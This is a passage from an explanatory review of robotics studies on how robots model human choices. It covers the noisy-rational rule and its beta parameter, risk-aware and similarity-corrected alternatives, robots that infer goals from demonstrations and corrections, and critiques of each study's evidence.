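
The set paths also made the task easier for the assistants, which would otherwise have to infer the user's goal as well. The paper does not report any participants with motor impairments, so the study can't show how well the correction works for people whose breathing is less consistent or who tire quickly.

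### When the robot is mistaken

A mismatch between user and machine can also arise because the machine is wrong. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that can explain what its records contain and accept corrections. Model reconciliation means finding and resolving differences between the user's understanding and the robot's.

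Suppose a user asks why the robot can't pick up a greenish cup. A language model matches the request to the robot's records. It checks whether the robot can recognize this kind of object, has detected one nearby, has the skill for the task, and has met the conditions for starting it. It then explains what is missing. If the user replies that the cup is on the table, a model that can interpret images checks the camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view.

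This approach doesn't need a noisy-rational model or a full account of the user's beliefs, because the user says what seems wrong. But the researchers ran no user study. They operated the real robot themselves and tested the software on 40 prepared situations, each run three times. The explanations were correct in all cases where the robot had failed to detect an object and in 78.79% of cases where a condition was not met. The suggested recoveries were correct 78.12% of the time.

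Some errors came from the robot's labels. For example, it listed a kitchen cabinet under an Ikea product name, which the language model sometimes misinterpreted as a bag. Adding a dictionary of unusual labels raised the score for unmet conditions to 92.42%. These scores average the judgments of one of the researchers and of the language model that produced the answers, though the two sets of judgments usually matched.

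Users could also introduce mistakes. If the robot has recorded that a microwave is closed and the user says it is open, the system changes its record without checking. This helps when the robot's sensors are wrong, but a mistaken user would make a correct record wrong. Besch and colleagues recommend a user study to learn whether people find the explanations helpful and work better with the robot. That study could also test how often users' corrections are right.

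## Robot experiments that change the choice rule itself

Correcting for misunderstood controls left the exponential, noisy-rational choice rule unchanged. Other researchers have changed the rule itself and tested the new versions with people, using the original as a baseline. If users are only noisier than expected, a better value of beta should be enough, so a new rule is useful only where no value of beta would work as well.

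### Choices that involve risk

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, describe a choice between $100 for certain and an 80% chance of $130. The gamble is worth $104 on average, so under the noisy-rational rule the probability of choosing it is always at least one half. But people tend to take the $100.

Kwon and colleagues therefore use cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics that adjusts both the rewards and the probabilities to reflect how people perceive them. A reward R has the perceived value

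v(R) = R^a for gains, and −λ × (−R)^b for losses

When a and b are below 1, a second $100 adds less than the first. When λ is above 1, losses count for more than gains of the same size. A probability p has the perceived weight

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

When c is below 1, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Losses have their own value of c. The robot multiplies values by weights to score each option, then puts the scores into the usual exponential rule, so the model still allows for random error.

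Suppose a is 0.88 and c is 0.61. The certain $100 has a score of 57.5. The $130 has a perceived value of 72.5, but its 80% chance counts as only 61%, so the gamble scores 44.0. The two models then predict:

| Beta | Chance of taking the $100, noisy-rational | Chance of taking the $100, risk-aware |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 12% | above 99% |

No beta takes the noisy-rational prediction above 50%. If most people choose the certain $100, the best-fitting beta is zero.

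Kwon and colleagues first compared the models in an online survey. Thirty people imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. They would pay a late fine if they stopped, or get a $500 ticket if they accelerated and the light turned red. The light turned red either 95% or 5% of the time. Most people stopped in both cases, although accelerating was the better choice on average when the risk was 5%.

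The models were about equally accurate at the higher risk (p = 0.67), but the risk-aware model was more accurate at the lower risk (p < 0.001). In separate questions where one option was much better, people chose it 93% of the time. The risk-aware model therefore matters most when the options have similar average values.

The survey is weaker evidence than its p-values suggest. Kwon and colleagues tested each model on the same choices they had used to fit it. The risk-aware model has more parameters, and with only two options it can match almost any split of choices between them. The tests also seem to use the number of repeated parameter estimates as the sample size, instead of the number of people. In a later survey with 50 participants, the test has 29 degrees of freedom, which matches the 30 parameter estimates the researchers drew for each model.

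An experiment in the appendix is more convincing. Seventeen people played two maze games. Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to each person's moves in one game, then used them to predict that person's moves in the other. The risk-aware model predicted better (p < 0.05). In one choice, 12 of the 17 chose a 5% chance of 25 points over a guaranteed 2 points. In another, 15 accepted a lower average reward to avoid a 5% chance of losing 10 points. Someone who gives small probabilities too much weight would make both choices.

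### Stacking cups with a robot

In the main live test, a person and a robot arm stacked five cups into a tower, and the robot had to predict which cups the person would take. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable one took less effort and earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. A large majority of the 50 people surveyed preferred the stable tower.

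Ten people from Stanford then built towers with the real robot. After ten practice rounds, each person built one tower with a noisy-rational robot and one with a risk-aware robot. People built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The noisy-rational robot predicted they would build the unstable one, so it often reached for the cup the person wanted and then had to change its plan.

Participants finished faster with the risk-aware robot (t(9) = 2.89, p < 0.05), and its hand travelled a shorter distance (t(9) = 2.24, p < 0.05). They also rated it more efficient (p < 0.05). Their preference for working with it was not quite significant (p < 0.07), and the differences in enjoyment and in how well they felt the robot understood them were not significant. The paper does not report how many points people earned or how many towers fell. Participants never built a tower alone, so both robots could have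 slowed them down compared with working alone.

The risk-aware model improved prediction and teamwork, and a better beta could not have made the noisy-rational model predict as well. But prospect theory may not have been necessary. With the values of a and c used above, the unstable tower scores 15.7 and the stable one 14.0, so the risk-aware robot would wrongly predict the unstable tower, as the noisy-rational one does. If a is 0.7, the scores are 6.8 and 8.1, and the robot correctly predicts the stable tower. The robot therefore needs data on how people choose in this task, and one that counted which tower people usually built might have done as well.

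Participants may also have disliked seeing a tower collapse, whatever it did to their score. If so, the noisy-rational rule could have predicted their choices if its rewards had included this dislike, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the choice rule or the reward was wrong.

### Routes that are nearly the same

The noisy-rational rule has another problem, even when nothing is uncertain. Suppose three routes to a goal are equally good. One goes left around an obstacle, and two almost identical ones go right. The rule gives each route a probability of one third, so it predicts that people will go right two thirds of the time. But most people would probably see this as a choice between left and right. Changing beta doesn't change the prediction, because the routes are equally good.

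Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, propose a rule called LESS that corrects for similarity:

P(route) ∝ exp(beta × value of the route) / (sum of its similarities to all routes, including itself)

Similarity is 1 for routes with identical features, such as length and distance from an obstacle, and falls toward 0 as the features become more different. If the left route has no similarity to the others, the chance of going right is:

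| Similarity between the two right-hand routes | Noisy-rational rule | LESS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 57% |
| 0.9 | 67% | 51% |
| 1 | 67% | 50% |

LESS takes the idea of merging buttons that have the same effect and applies it to actions that are similar but not identical. This is useful for robot arms, which can make endless small variations of the same movement.

Bobu and colleagues tested the rule online with 80 people, three of whom failed an attention check. One group chose between a left and a right route of equal length, and 47.5% went left. The other group had two more right-hand routes to choose from. For this group, the noisy-rational rule predicted that 23% would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. In fact, 41% went left, which differed significantly from the noisy-rational prediction (p < 0.05) but not from the LESS prediction (p = 0.4).

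The second group had only 37 people, so the result can't show that LESS is exactly right. Bobu and colleagues also set the similarities by hand, counting the three right-hand routes as a single option. But a badly chosen beta can't explain the noisy-rational rule's error, because the first group's choices had already shown how much people liked each side.

### Similar movements and goal inference

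A robot that uses the noisy-rational rule learns too little from a demonstration when many other movements resemble it, because the rule spreads the probability across all of them, and too much when few do. In simulations, LESS inferred people's preferences more accurately when the simulated people followed LESS, and the noisy-rational rule did better when they followed that rule, so any benefit of LESS for real users depends on how they choose.

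Twelve people then guided a real robot arm by hand as it carried a coffee mug. Their three tasks were to keep the mug close to the table, away from a laptop, and away from their own body. The arm can move in endless ways, so the robot compared each demonstration with a random sample of other movements. Bobu and colleagues repeated the inference with ten different samples of each size, from 10 movements to 1,000, and measured how much the results varied.

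In the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent results with samples of 10, 30 or 100 movements (p < 0.001), but the difference was not significant with 300 or 1,000. The table task showed a similar advantage for LESS. In the third task, the two rules differed significantly only with 1,000 movements. When the robot combined all 12 people's demonstrations, the other rule was more consistent in the laptop task, although the difference shrank with larger samples.

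This experiment measured consistency but not accuracy. A robot with a beta of zero would be perfectly consistent, because it would never learn anything. Lowering beta might therefore have made the noisy-rational results more consistent. The robot also didn't act on its inferences, so the study doesn't show whether either method would improve the robot's help or users' experience.

### Users who can't show what they want

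A robot can also infer the wrong goal by assuming people have options they lack. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes someone using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee. The person wants to keep the cup upright but has trouble with the controls, and even their best attempt spills three quarters of the coffee. If the robot assumes they could have made any movement, it concludes that they wanted to spill the coffee.

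The mistake comes from the list of available options in the noisy-rational formula. Suppose the robot considers two equally likely goals, saving the coffee and spilling it, and the value of a movement is the share of the coffee saved or spilled. The robot might assume that the person could spill 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, when in fact they could only manage 75% or 100%. After a demonstration that spills 75%, the probability that the person wants to save the coffee is:

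| Beta | Robot assumes all five options | Robot knows the two real options |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 38% | 56% |
| 5 | 8% | 78% |

A higher beta helps only if the set of options is right. Otherwise, any beta above zero leads the robot to favour the wrong goal, and raising beta makes it more confident in that mistake.

A robot rarely knows exactly what a person can do. It can't wait to see all their options, because people try to give good demonstrations and so seldom choose the worse ones. If someone with a beta of 5 can either tilt the cup or turn it over completely, the chance that they turn it over even once in 50 attempts is at most 29%.

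Jonnavittula and Losey therefore start with the person's demonstrations and add variations that the person could probably also have made. Some contain small random errors, some use fewer joystick commands, and others hold the commands steadier. The resulting set may leave out things the person can do, but they argue that assuming too few options is safer than assuming too many. They prove that if the person always picks their best option, a robot that assumes too few will at worst learn nothing, while one that assumes too many can become certain of the wrong goal.

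In the live study, ten students used a joystick to show a robot arm how to do three tasks, including carrying coffee. The researchers deliberately made the tasks hard. For example, moving the arm sideways in the coffee task also tilted the cup. They compared three versions of the robot. One assumed that participants could make any movement, another considered only random variations of their demonstrations, and the third used all three kinds of variation.

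The third version estimated the intended goal most accurately and learned movements close to the best possible. The paper charts these results but reports no significance tests for them. After seeing what each version had learned, participants rated the third version significantly higher (p < 0.01), and one called it "the only one I would trust".

The new method improved the robot's inference, its later movements and users' ratings. The study has no formal unassisted condition, but the demonstrations show what participants could do on their own. The robot that assumed they could make any movement learned to copy their flawed attempts, while the robot using the new method made the movement they wanted. This is promising for people with motor impairments, although none of the tests involved limitations that participants had outside the laboratory.

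### Corrections that match none of the robot's hypotheses

In other cases, the robot's list of possible goals is incomplete. For example, a person may push a robot arm to keep a cup upright when every goal on the list concerns the cup's height above the table. The push also changes the cup's height a little, so the robot may wrongly infer that the person cares about height.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use beta to detect this problem. Their robot estimates a new beta for each correction. If a push looks inefficient for everything the robot knows about, the estimate is low and the robot learns little or nothing from the push.

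To estimate beta quickly, the robot compares the person's push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

estimated beta = k / (2 × effort weight × (size of the push² − size of the smallest push²))

Here k is the number of directions in which the person can push, and the effort weight reflects how much they dislike pushing. Suppose k is 7, the weight is 1 and the push has size 2. If the smallest push with the same effect has size 1.8, beta is about 4.6, so the person probably meant to change that feature. If a push of size 0.5 would have had the same effect, beta is only 0.9, and they probably meant to change something else.

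Twelve people corrected a robot arm in four tasks. The robot's model included the feature that participants had to correct in only two of the tasks. Participants did each task both with a robot that estimated beta and with one that kept beta fixed and learned from every correction.

When the robot knew the relevant feature, the two methods did equally well (p = 0.9991). When it did not, the robot that estimated beta ended up closer to the behaviour participants wanted (p = 0.001). Participants also noticed fewer unwanted changes with this robot (p = 0.0046), but their ratings of whether it completed the task correctly (p = 0.348) or understood what they wanted (p = 0.46) did not differ significantly between the methods. This pattern makes sense because ignoring a correction prevents a new mistake but doesn't fix the original problem.

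The robot's inference and behaviour improved, and users felt slightly better. The solution here is a better beta, but it has to change from one correction to the next. A low fixed beta would also have reduced the unwanted changes, but the robot would have learned less from useful corrections.

The method can fail when an unknown goal resembles a known one. In a separate test with demonstrations, 12 people moved the robot's arm while keeping a cup away from their body, a goal the robot could not consider. From one starting position, some of these movements also kept the cup away from a laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that people wanted to protect the laptop.

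### Fitting beta to each kind of feedback

Steering a robot through a task takes more skill than saying which of two recorded movements is better, so one beta may not suit both kinds of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, fitted a separate beta to each kind and compared the results with those from a default beta of 1.

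Ghosal and colleagues had seven people move a marker around a grid of coloured squares, each worth a known number of points. The marker moved six times a second and kept sliding unless they pressed a key, so good demonstrations were difficult. The participants also compared pairs of recorded routes, with no time limit. Everyone did both tasks for five sets of rewards. The researchers fitted beta to four sets and tested how well a program could infer the rewards in the fifth.

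The fitted beta improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people were close to optimal. The benefit was clearest when the program could choose which kind of feedback to use (p = 0.0001), because it could rely less on the unreliable demonstrations. The p-values may be too small if the tests treated the seven people's 35 trials as independent. The study measured only inference. Participants didn't work with a robot that used the results, and they didn't rate how well it had understood them.

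Setting beta too high does more harm than setting it too low. If someone mistakenly picks an option worth 1 less than the best one, the probability of that choice under their true goal is at most 0.37 at a beta of 1 and at most 0.007 at a beta of 5. At the higher value, a single mistake can almost rule out the right goal. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) extends work on combining feedback to six types, including ratings and corrections.

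Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with lasting biases to see how far a fitted beta could compensate. They scored each result from 0 (as good as knowing the person's true rewards) to 1 (no better than acting at random). For people who undervalued future rewards and focused on the most intense moments, the default beta scored 0.37 and the fitted one 0.11. A program that knew the exact biases scored 0.05. But for people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen, fitting beta did not improve the score.
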